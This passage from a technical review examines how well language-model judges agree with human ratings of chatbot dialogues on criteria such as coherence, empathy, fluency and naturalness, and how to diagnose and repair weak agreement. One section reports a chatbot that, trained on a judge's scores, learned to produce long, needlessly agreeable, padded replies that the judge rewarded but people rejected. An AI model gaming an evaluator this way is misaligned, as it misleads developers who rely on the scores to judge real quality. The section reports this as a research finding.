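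| Engagingness | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Groundedness | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Overall quality | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Understandability is missing because Gemini gave every reply the top mark, which leaves the correlation undefined. People also gave almost every reply a high mark. On Topical-Chat, the same question had separated people from the model quite well.

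Given no examples, Gemini gave overall quality scores that agreed with people's on the human-written replies but not on the machine-written ones, which are the ones a developer needs to score. With 23 replies in each group, the 95% intervals are wide, at 0.30 to 0.83 for the human-written replies and −0.41 to 0.41 for the machine-written ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that language models struggle to evaluate text from other language models, but their smaller judges don't fit that explanation. Mistral 7B agreed with people slightly better on the machine-written replies (0.33) than on the human-written ones (0.20).

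Mistral also reached 0.40 for coherence over all the replies, while Gemini was the worst of the four judges at −0.28. A developer who chose a judge by its agreement on overall quality would have chosen the wrong judge for coherence.

The six examples raised Gemini's agreement on the overall quality of machine-written replies from zero to 0.66, but agreement on their naturalness and coherence stayed close to zero. On human-written replies, agreement on groundedness fell from 0.84 to 0.08. One or two unusual replies may account for much of the 0.84, since the Spearman correlation for the same scores was 0.59. The examples came from the conversation that the researchers were testing, so a developer with a new scenario would first have to collect some ratings for it.

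Asking Gemini to choose between the two replies for each turn worked without any examples. The researchers repeated each choice 50 times, and the share of choices that went to the machine's reply correlated at 0.66 with the share of people who preferred that reply.

### Therapy conversations

In *StoryMI*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested judges on therapy conversations in which language models play both therapist and client. The therapist should practise motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 complete dialogues, 20 from each of six models, on a scale of 1 to 5. These are the judges' Pearson correlations with the experts:

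| Criterion | GPT-5 Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Depth (psychological insight) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Progress towards a resolution | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Adherence to the counselling method | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for GPT-5 Nano, 0.33 for depth and 0.36 for progress, but the pattern is the same. With 120 dialogues, a correlation of 0.10 has a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.27, so even the upper end is low.

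Disagreement between the experts can't explain the result for adherence. Their weighted kappa was 0.79 on that criterion, compared with 0.51 over all six. Meng and colleagues conclude that judges can assess visible features, such as whether a conversation moves forward, but that people are still needed to assess technique and authenticity. Adherence doesn't quite fit this division, because parts of it are visible too. The researchers measured some of it by counting the therapist's questions and reflections of the client's words.

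The judges also gave high marks to almost everything. For the dialogues that GPT-5 Nano wrote, the average empathy score was 4.90 out of 5 from GPT-5 Nano itself and 4.98 from GLM-5. Scores that vary so little are unlikely to correlate strongly with anything. The experts were sometimes generous too, with an average empathy score of 4.97 for the dialogues from Llama 3.1.

But some of the judge's errors were so large that a developer who used its scores to choose between two sessions would have kept the worse one. In that session, the therapist kept opening with "That sounds like", repeatedly praised the same breathing exercise, and ended abruptly. The experts gave it 1 for naturalness and 2 for everything else, while the judge gave it 4 for depth and 5 for everything else. The experts gave the much better session 4s and 5s, but the judge scored it lower than the first on coherence, progress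 and naturalness and the same on the other three criteria.

A judge's bias towards its own writing doesn't seem to be the cause, since GLM-5 scored GPT-5 Nano's dialogues higher than GPT-5 Nano did on five of the six criteria.

### Empathy and ethics under pressure

Empathy was the strongest criterion in another study of emotional conversations. For *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user that describes questionable behaviour, makes excuses for it and becomes more hostile as the conversation goes on. Five chatbots, from the small Cosmo-3B to GPT-4o, replied. Three trained annotators rated 70 of the dialogues from 1 to 10, using the same rubric as the judge, GPT-4o.

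The second column below shows the reliability of the annotators' average rating. Its square root is the highest correlation to expect from a judge, as in the earlier calculation for Topical-Chat. The last column compares the judge's correlation with that maximum.

| Criterion | Reliability of ratings | Judge's Spearman ρ | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.72 | 0.65 | 77% |
| Respectful tone | 0.68 | 0.54 | 65% |
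| Specificity and engagement | 0.72 | 0.38 | 45% |
| Ethical guidance | 0.69 | 0.34 | 41% |

Deng and colleagues partly attribute the judge's weak result on ethical guidance to lower agreement among the annotators. Their figures don't support this, because the annotators were about as consistent on ethical guidance as on the other criteria. The judge must have scored it on a different basis from the annotators. It may, for example, have rewarded a standard warning that people found empty, but the correlations alone cannot show this.

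Reply length probably distorts the judge's scores for specificity and engagement. Llama 2's replies averaged 170 tokens, against 64 for GPT-4o's, and were very repetitive, yet the judge gave them its second-highest scores on this criterion. The researchers think the length made the replies seem more detailed than they were.

The range of quality probably helps explain why a judge recognized empathy here but not in the therapy conversations. GPT-4o's average empathy scores ranged from 4.2 for Cosmo-3B to 7.4 for GPT-4o itself, so it could agree with people to some extent just by marking down the weakest chatbot. The standard was also different. Clinical experts may notice that a sympathetic sentence does nothing for the client, while a judge may only check that the sentence is there.

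### Fluency in personal recommendations

The highest rank correlation among these studies is for fluency. In *SocialPersona*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models recommend things to people based on their social media posts. Three annotators rated 30 of the replies from 0 to 5. The Spearman correlations between GPT-5.5's ratings and the annotators' average ratings were 0.76 for fluency, 0.65 for concreteness and 0.58 for coverage, which is how well a reply addresses the user's interests. For Qwen3.7-Max, they were 0.72, 0.58 and 0.52. The annotators also agreed with one another most on fluency and least on coverage.

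These correlations are higher than they would be in ordinary use because of how the researchers chose the 30 replies. They took ten that GPT-5.5 had scored low, ten in the middle and ten high, so the sample has more very good and very bad replies than usual. One of the six models was also noticeably weaker than the rest. GPT-5.5 gave it an average of about 3 for fluency in two of the four test settings, while the best model always averaged above 4.

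With 30 replies, the interval for fluency runs from 0.55 to 0.88 and the one for coverage from 0.28 to 0.78. The result is encouraging for fluency, but it doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 judges fluency better than coverage. For coverage, the judge also had a human-checked list of the user's interests. If it had to work out those interests itself, it would probably agree with people less.

### Scoring a dialogue and ranking systems

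A judge that is mediocre at scoring single dialogues can still be good at comparing chatbots. The clearest evidence comes from *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), where the judge, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with people well on naturalness but only moderately on coherence. The study tested 12 systems, which combined four models with three agent programs. Each system had to fix software problems by talking to a simulated user. People rated 360 of these dialogues, 30 per system, on a scale from 1 to 3.

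King and Flanigan then took every pair of systems whose human ratings differed significantly and checked whether the judge ranked the same system higher. It did so for all 42 such pairs on naturalness and for 43 of the 51 (84%) on coherence.

Averaging explains most of the difference between scoring dialogues and ranking systems. Suppose a judge's coherence scores average 2.4 for one system and 2.1 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.8 for each. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random dialogue from the first system will outscore a random one from the second only about 60% of the time, but the averages of 30 dialogues from each will be in the right order about 93% of the time.

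Averaging removes random errors but not consistent ones. If a judge always gives half a point too much to replies with bullet points, testing it on more dialogues makes it more certain to favour a chatbot that uses them. A consistent error may have affected the coding study. People gave the highest coherence ratings to GPT-5 mini running in the researchers' own agent program, but the judge scored that system no higher than GPT-5 mini in the other programs. The judge's ranking was mostly right, but a developer using it to choose the most coherent system would have missed the one that people rated highest.

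The 84% also leaves out the hardest comparisons. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, and the test excluded the 15 pairs whose human coherence ratings did not differ significantly. A developer comparing two versions of the same chatbot will often have a pair like those.

Naturalness was probably easier to judge in these dialogues than in ordinary chat because some systems failed in obvious ways. GPT-5 sometimes repeated parts of its hidden instructions to the user, and one of the open models, Devstral 2 Small, never answered the user in about a quarter to a third of its dialogues. Such failures are much easier to notice than slight stiffness in a competent reply.

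Personalized chat is another case where agreement on single replies was modest but the ranking was clear. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (Zhang and Traum, 2026) used 20 dialogues with three replies each, one by a person and two by systems built on T5, an older model. Two people, one of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the replies for overall quality from 1 to 5, as did o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

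The paper describes the agreement between people and judges as very high, but the correlations in its own results are moderate. The researchers calculated them separately for each source of replies and then averaged them:

| Pair | Average Pearson r for ratings |
|---|---|
| The two people | 0.44 |
| o1 and each person | 0.42 and 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and each person | 0.45 and 0.29 |

The judges agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. This is a reasonable result, but agreement between two raters on 20 dialogues is a low standard. A correlation of 0.44 from 20 replies has a confidence interval of about 0 to 0.74, so finding no significant difference between people and judges is weak evidence that they are equally accurate.

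All four raters nevertheless gave the human replies the highest average score by a wide margin. All four also scored the simpler T5 system slightly above the more elaborate one, although that difference was not significant.

A developer therefore needs two separate tests. The first checks whether a judge can flag bad conversations by measuring its agreement with people on the dialogues of a single chatbot, because a correlation over several chatbots can come mostly from differences between them. In the role-play results, the correlation for overall quality was 0.52 over all the replies but zero over the machine-written ones. The second test checks whether the judge can choose between chatbots by comparing its ranking with people's, using chatbots about as close in quality as the ones it will compare.

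### Ten criteria in a shared task

A shared task in 2025 covered more criteria than any of these studies. Track 1 of the twelfth Dialog System Technology Challenge (DSTC12) asked teams to score whole conversations between people and chatbots on ten criteria, including empathy, trust, relevance, curiosity and non-repetition. Teams could use only models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. They had 185 rated dialogues for development, and the test set contained another 120.

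Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*, entered prompted judges, regression models, classifiers and a mixture of methods. On average over the ten criteria, none beat the organizers' baseline, which was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one prompt for all the criteria. The team's prompted judges came second. The averages were a poor guide to the best judge for a particular criterion, because the classifiers had one of the team's lowest averages but did better than all the other approaches on six criteria, including empathy.

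The ratings were a weak basis for comparison. Only one person rated each dialogue, sometimes a crowd worker and sometimes a member of a laboratory, so nobody can estimate how much the raters would have agreed. Only 54 of the 185 development dialogues had a score for every criterion. The relevance scale also changed, from 0 to 100 in the development data to 1 to 10 in the test data. Most of the development scores for relevance were between 6 and 10, so some raters may have used a ten-point scale while others used the full hundred, which would put their dialogues in the wrong order.

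The contest's organizers ranked entries by the average absolute value of the Spearman correlation, so a correlation of −0.4 counted as much as one of 0.4. When Elizabeth and colleagues chose prompts and models on their validation data, the combination with the highest absolute correlation differed from the one with the highest positive correlation on five of the ten criteria, which means that the strongest correlation on those five was negative. On these criteria, the contest's rule would have favoured a judge that tended to rank better dialogues below worse ones.

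The part of the conversation that the judge read mattered slightly more than the choice of model. The team got the best validation result for empathy from the last 40% of the dialogue, and for trust from the complete dialogue. They tried many combinations on few dialogues, so some of these choices may have scored best by chance, but it is still worth testing whether a judge does better with less text.

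### Training a chatbot to please a judge

A judge that agrees with people on today's replies may stop doing so once developers train a chatbot on its scores. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small chatbot this way on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations that people wrote. Their judge used what the person in the dataset had said next as a reference, and scored how similar each reply was in meaning and how much of the reference's information it included. They also tried scoring intention and style, but dropped both because the judge agreed poorly with human raters on them.

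Training the chatbot on the judge's scores raised its total score to about 1.8 out of 2 when it could reason before replying. But when people compared its replies with the real ones without knowing which was which, they preferred the chatbot's 36.5% of the time before training and never after it. The chatbot had learned to write long replies full of needless agreement and extra details, which made them more likely to include whatever the judge gave points for.

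A chatbot can also exploit the preferences of a reference-free judge. A developer who trains on a judge's scores, or spends weeks adjusting a chatbot's prompt to raise them, needs new human ratings of the resulting replies. The judge's agreement with people, measured at the start, applies only to the kind of replies the chatbot wrote then.

### Which criteria were weakest and strongest

The table leaves out overall quality and studies that have no comparable results for separate criteria. The studies use different coefficients, so figures can only be compared within a row.

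| Dialogues | Judge | Items | Weakest criterion | Strongest criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play, no examples | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 replies | Coherence (r = −0.28) | Groundedness (r = 0.48) |
| Role-play, six examples | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 replies | Groundedness (r = 0.21) | Engagingness (r = 0.48) |
| Therapy | GPT-5 Nano | 120 dialogues | Empathy (r = 0.01) | Progress (r = 0.43) |
| Therapy | GLM-5 | 120 dialogues | Empathy (r = 0.03) | Progress (r = 0.54) |
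| Coding | Gemma 4 31B | 360 dialogues | Coherence (κ = 0.51) | Naturalness (κ = 0.70) |
| Recommendations | GPT-5.5 | 30 replies | Coverage (ρ = 0.58) | Fluency (ρ = 0.76) |
| Sensitive conversations | GPT-4o | 70 dialogues | Ethical guidance (ρ = 0.34) | Empathy (ρ = 0.65) |

Judges are most consistently weak at assessing coherence. It was never their strongest criterion in the three studies that measured it, and it was also the weakest for GPT-4 and Themis on Topical-Chat. The definitions of coherence differ, from a valid next reply in role-play to a logical path towards a solution in coding, but they all require the judge to relate what a chatbot says to the earlier conversation. This seems to be harder for judges than assessing a sentence by itself, though none of these studies tested that explanation directly.

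How well judges agree with people on naturalness and empathy depends on the dialogues. Agreement on naturalness was good in the coding dialogues, where some systems broke down, but close to zero for GPT-5 Nano in the therapy dialogues, where the sentences were fluent. Empathy had the lowest agreement of the criteria in therapy and the highest in a study that included one very weak chatbot. A published correlation for either criterion is therefore of little use unless readers know how much the replies differed in quality.

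Agreement on overall quality is also a poor guide to agreement on the separate criteria. In role-play, agreement was higher on overall quality than on any single criterion, both with and without examples, even though Gemini's scores for the naturalness and coherence of machine-written replies were nearly useless.

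## Finding out why a criterion is judged badly, and repairing it

A low correlation on one criterion can have several causes, and they need different repairs. A new prompt won't help if all the replies are equally good, and more human ratings won't help if the judge lowers its coherence scores for bad spelling. These causes are listed roughly from the cheapest to check to the most expensive:

| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
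|---|---|---|
| The raters disagree | Pairs of raters have a low correlation | Rewrite the question or add raters |
| The replies are too alike | Human ratings vary much less than in earlier tests | Compare the size of the judge's errors instead |
| The instructions differ | The prompt and the raters' instructions have different wording or scales | Copy the raters' instructions |
| The judge confuses criteria | Damage to one quality lowers the scores for others | Sharpen the definition, though this often fails |
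| The judge favours machine writing | It overrates machine replies more than human ones | Measure the difference and correct for it |

The ceiling calculated from the agreement between raters already tests for the first cause.

### Replies that are all about equally good

When nearly all the replies are good, a judge's correlation with people falls even if the judge is no worse than before. Suppose its scores follow the human ratings along a straight line, with random errors of a fixed size. Let r be its correlation on an old set of replies, and let u be the standard deviation of the human ratings in a new set divided by that in the old one. The correlation on the new set is then

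r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

In the old set, the human ratings account for a share r² of the variation in the judge's scores, and errors account for the remaining 1 − r². In the new set, the errors are as large as before, but the part due to the human ratings shrinks to r²u², where u is the spread of the human ratings in the new set divided by their spread in the old set. If r is 0.60 and the spread halves, the correlation falls to 0.30 / √(0.64 + 0.09) = 0.35.

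| Spread of new ratings | If r was 0.60 | If r was 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the old | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Half | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| A quarter | 0.18 | 0.32 |

To check for this, a developer can fit a line for each set that predicts the judge's scores from the human ratings, then compare the standard deviations of the errors around the two lines. If they are about equal, the narrow spread explains the drop. If the errors are larger in the new set, the judge is worse at scoring those replies.

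The formula ignores noise in the human ratings, which doesn't shrink when the replies become more alike. With the noise in the Topical-Chat naturalness ratings, halving the spread of true quality would lower a correlation of 0.60 to about 0.28, because the highest correlation possible with that noise would also fall, from 0.86 to 0.64.

The effect is well documented outside dialogue. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) divided recordings into quality bands and found that correlations within a band differed greatly from those over the full data. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) found that agreement with people fell when only the best systems were kept. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes a case where ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with human judgments when the systems were close in quality.

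A narrow spread of ratings does not explain every bad result, though. It cannot make a positive correlation negative, such as Gemini's −0.28 for coherence in role-play, although chance can do so in a small sample. It also does not easily explain GPT-5 Nano's correlation of 0.01 for naturalness in the therapy dialogues. Even if the ratings there varied only a quarter as much as those on which a judge reaches 0.60, the formula would still predict 0.18.

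The test set should have the same range of quality as the replies the judge will score in use. Adding terrible replies will raise the correlation, but *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that including systems of varied quality can inflate agreement even when a judge cannot separate the best systems. If the range is narrow, using more raters per reply and comparing replies directly are better ways to detect small differences.

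### Instructions and scales that differ

Reading the judge's prompt beside the raters' instructions takes a few minutes and can reveal mismatches that are otherwise easy to miss. For example, G-Eval's fluency prompt has a three-point scale and a definition that both differ from the raters'. Chiang and Lee found that this mismatch significantly lowered the Pearson correlation when ChatGPT analysed each summary before scoring it, though they don't report by how much. They think a model that analyses first follows the criterion in its prompt more closely, so a wrong criterion does more harm.

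A shorter scale can also hide differences between texts by itself. If people rate most texts 4 or 5, a judge with three levels may give nearly all of them a 3. The remedy is to give the judge the raters' exact wording and scale, even if the developer could write something better. A better definition should go to the raters as well, which means collecting new ratings.

A judge can also score replies more generously than people do. *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?* (2026), which tests chatbots as emotional companions, found that judges often gave higher scores than people, so the researchers relied mainly on rankings. With a generous judge, too many bad replies pass a fixed threshold, so a developer should set the threshold using replies that people have rated.

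Rankings didn't remove all the disagreement in that study. Two judges ranked six chatbots almost identically (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.97), but the rank correlation between each judge and people was only 0.55. That correlation is very rough because it is based on only six chatbots, but this is another case in which judges agreed with each other much more than with people.

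### Criteria that the judge confuses

A coherence score that partly measures grammar is misleading even if it correlates well with people's coherence ratings. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes this as a problem of discriminant validity, the requirement that a measure of one quality should not also measure another.

Existing scores can give a first warning that a criterion is being judged badly. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) noticed that GPT-3.5's scores for one quality of a news summary sometimes agreed better with people's ratings of a different quality than with their ratings of the same one. Its scores for different criteria were also more alike than people's were. GPT-4 agreed with people much better overall, but its scores seemed to distinguish the criteria even less.

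A judge's scores for different criteria can correlate highly without the judge confusing the criteria, because people's ratings of different criteria are related too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 12 judges on essays. The raw correlations between their scores for different traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, similar to those of some human raters. After the researchers adjusted for each essay's general level, the correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Some human raters' correlations were near zero, and others' were about as high as the judges'. A developer should therefore compare a judge's correlations with those of people who scored the same replies, rather than with zero.

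Damaging one quality on purpose is a stronger test. Hu, Gao and colleagues took 1,000 good texts: 400 summaries of news or dialogues, 300 paraphrases and 300 descriptions of data. They damaged each in 18 ways, with simple rules for four kinds of damage and GPT-4 for the rest. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus 13B then scored the texts from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, with a separate prompt for each. The criteria were:

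- fluency, coherence, grammaticality, simplicity and readability, which concern the writing;
- faithfulness, non-contradiction, non-hallucination, informativeness and adequacy, which compare the text with its source;
- overall quality.

The judges analysed before scoring, and the researchers averaged ten attempts. To save money, GPT-4 scored only a fifth of the data. The table has the average fall in GPT-3.5's scores after four kinds of damage, with the targeted criterion in bold:

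| Damage | Grammaticality | Non-contradiction | Coherence | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | **3.65** | 1.22 | 1.16 | 0.61 |
| A fact that conflicts with the source | 2.78 | **3.68** | 2.91 | 2.52 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.14 | **0.15** | 0.14 |
| A missing sentence | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | **0.11** |

In one example, a summary says that Josh can get a Samsung tablet more cheaply than an Apple one. The damaged version recommends Apple and tells Josh to avoid Samsung. Such errors leave the grammar intact but lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points on average. GPT-3.5 also lowered coherence nearly 20 times as much for a conflicting fact as for sentences in the wrong order. A factual error seems to have lowered its scores on every criterion.

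GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting damage. When a sentence was missing, for example, GPT-4's overall score fell by 0.77 points, compared with 0.10 for GPT-3.5. But GPT-4 also changed unrelated scores more, especially after grammatical errors and contradictions. Prometheus was worst at both detecting damage and keeping unrelated scores stable, although its prompt included a reference answer. Hu, Gao and colleagues suggest that this may be due to its small size and its training data from GPT-4.

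The smaller damage test in the Themis paper covered fluency, coherence, informativeness and consistency. Hu and colleagues' results for the undamaged criteria also varied by type of text (lower numbers are better):

| Judge | Dialogue summaries | News summaries | Paraphrases | Descriptions of data | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Prometheus | 1.10 | 1.43 | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.27 |
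| Themis | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Prometheus did worse than GPT-4 on average but slightly better on dialogue summaries. However, a summary of a dialogue is very different from a reply in one, and neither test covered open-ended chat or engagingness. Contradictions are also a less clear case in chat, because a reply that contradicts the conversation really is less coherent. In their study of 30 models, Zhang and colleagues damaged chat replies but measured only whether the relevant score fell.

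A developer can run the missing test on about 50 good replies. Changing "Apparently they have three hearts" to "Apparently they has three heart" should lower fluency and probably naturalness, but not coherence or groundedness. People need to check which criteria each change affects. In the study by Hu, Gao and colleagues, annotators agreed with the researchers' expectations in 94% of cases when given detailed definitions, but in only 77% when given just the criterion's name.

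The judges depended much less on definitions. GPT-3.5 behaved almost identically with five versions of each definition, from a bare name to a full rubric, although shorter versions made its scores for different criteria more alike. The five versions all had roughly the same meaning, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the harm from G-Eval's fluency prompt. A definition probably matters most when it differs from what the name suggests. On Topical-Chat, for example, engagingness is defined as "presents an interesting fact", which is not what most people mean by the word.

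### A preference for machine-written text

In the G-Eval paper, Liu and colleagues tested whether their judge, GPT-4, favoured machine writing. They used news summaries, written by freelance writers and by GPT-3.5, that other people had already compared. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores even where people had preferred the human ones. It still scored the human summaries higher when people preferred them than when they didn't, so its scores partly reflected quality.

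Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that such good summaries are hard to tell apart. People hardly agreed on which was better (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.07, where 0 means no more agreement than chance). The second is that a model may use the same idea of quality when it writes and when it judges.

Disagreement among people makes it uncertain whether the summaries they preferred were really better. But random disagreement would not make a judge score GPT-3.5's summaries higher every time. Either those summaries were better on average, or GPT-4 scored them higher for reasons people didn't share.

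A fair test therefore has to separate preference from quality. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between items, such as products and research papers, described by people or by models. It counted a bias only where models chose the model-written version more often than human judges did, and found one in most cases. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed those choices and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing. If that is right, replacing the judge with a model from another company won't remove the bias.

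*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a different result for medical conversations. Eight models wrote and ranked conversations of two to eight turns, with 1,600 judgments at each of four lengths. The judges ranked their own conversations higher than other judges ranked the same ones. One model's conversations became less competitive, and the share of other models' conversations that it ranked below its own fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but it still ranked its own higher than the other judges did. The number of turns had no consistent effect.

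The two findings can both be true. The medical study compared models with other models, so it could not detect a preference they all share. The tasks also differed, since choosing a product from a description is not much like judging a consultation.

The role-play dialogues are evidence against a general preference for machine writing. Most participants chose the human-written reply in 20 of the 23 turns Lu and colleagues tested, and Gemini's choices broadly followed theirs. But the machine replies came from a small fine-tuned model and got worse as the conversation went on, so the difference in quality may have outweighed any bias.

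*Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the difference between a judge's score for its own response and a "gold" judgment of that response's quality. A developer can adapt this by using human ratings as the gold judgment. Suppose people give human replies an average of 4.2 and machine replies 3.8, while the judge gives them 4.0 and 4.4. The judge underrates the human replies by 0.2 and overrates the machine replies by 0.6, so it favours the machine by 0.8 points. Comparing only the judge's own averages would show a difference of 0.4.

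A judge's preference for machine-written text doesn't affect a comparison between two language-model chatbots if it raises both scores equally. It does matter when a developer compares a chatbot with human staff or tries to make the chatbot's replies sound less like a machine's. If one chatbot uses the same model as the judge, adding a second judge from another model family is a sensible precaution.

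### What repairs to the prompt can achieve

Copying the raters' instructions doesn't help if they were vague or nobody kept them. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator*, describe a method called AutoCalibrate that works out a rubric from human-scored examples:

1. GPT-4 reads a few scored texts and drafts the criteria that would explain the scores. It repeats this with different examples to produce many drafts.
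2. The judge scores the human-rated texts with each draft, and the drafts that agree best with people go forward.
3. GPT-4 reads texts on which a draft and people strongly disagreed, and revises the draft.
4. The best of the drafts and revisions becomes the rubric.

These are the average rank correlations with human ratings, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Task | No criteria in the prompt | AutoCalibrate |
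|---|---|---|
| News summaries (NewsRoom) | 0.578 | 0.638 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 0.493 | 0.529 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.344 | 0.382 |
| Invented facts in summaries | 0.643 | 0.703 |

The gains of 0.04 to 0.06 were measured against a prompt that named the criterion without explaining it, so the improvement over the raters' own instructions could be smaller. None of the tasks was dialogue. Eight to twelve examples were enough for each draft, and rubrics that described every score did no better than general descriptions of good and bad texts.

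The drafts can also show what raters cared about. For the fluency of news summaries, GPT-4 added that a summary should be in the right format and not a list of bullet points. That revision raised the rank correlation only from 0.62 to 0.64, but it gave the developer something specific to ask the raters about.

Choosing the best of many rubric drafts makes the winner look better than it is. If 20 drafts all had a true correlation of 0.60, the best would reach about 0.75 on 60 replies by luck alone, assuming independent errors. The real inflation is smaller because every draft scores the same replies, so the errors are partly shared, but it could still exceed AutoCalibrate's gains. The final rubric therefore needs to be tested on ratings that weren't used to choose it.

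Adding scored examples to the prompt has mixed results. Hu, Gao and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5 on SummEval, and these are the average Pearson correlations with people:

| Output | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.456 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.515 | 0.372 | 0.487 |

Five examples helped when the judge gave only a score, but examples made it worse when it wrote an analysis first. GPT-3.5 wrote the analyses in those examples, and the researchers suspect that it also mixed up the criteria. In the role-play study, six examples helped on most criteria but lowered agreement on groundedness, so each criterion needs to be tested separately before and after adding examples.

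A vague criterion can also be split into checks. For coherence, a judge could answer separately whether the reply responds to the last message, contradicts anything earlier, or changes the subject without reason. The answers make it easier to see what went wrong, but the evidence that they improve agreement with people is weak. Hu and colleagues had judges list the relevant faults before scoring, and separately had them check and revise their own evaluations. They also told judges to consider only the stated criterion. Some of these changes helped a little, but none generally had a large effect.

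*HD-Eval* splits criteria into finer ones and did slightly better than a GPT-4 judge on Topical-Chat. The gain may not come from the splitting, because it also uses human ratings to fit how it combines the finer scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* favours scoring each criterion in a separate prompt to protect against halo effects. This is still sensible, but the judges in the damage test confused the criteria even though they scored each one in a separate prompt.

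A stronger model and a better prompt may not be enough to make a judge agree with people on a criterion. Gandhi and colleagues tested three judges for everyday dialogue on 50 human-rated samples, and Claude Opus 4.5 did best. After extensive prompt engineering, its correlations with people were still only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style, compared with more than 0.5 for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. With 50 samples, the 95% confidence interval for 0.34 runs from about 0.07 to 0.56, so it is worth collecting more ratings before giving up on the judge. If the correlation stays that low on a larger set where the raters agree with one another and the replies vary in quality, people should score that criterion instead.
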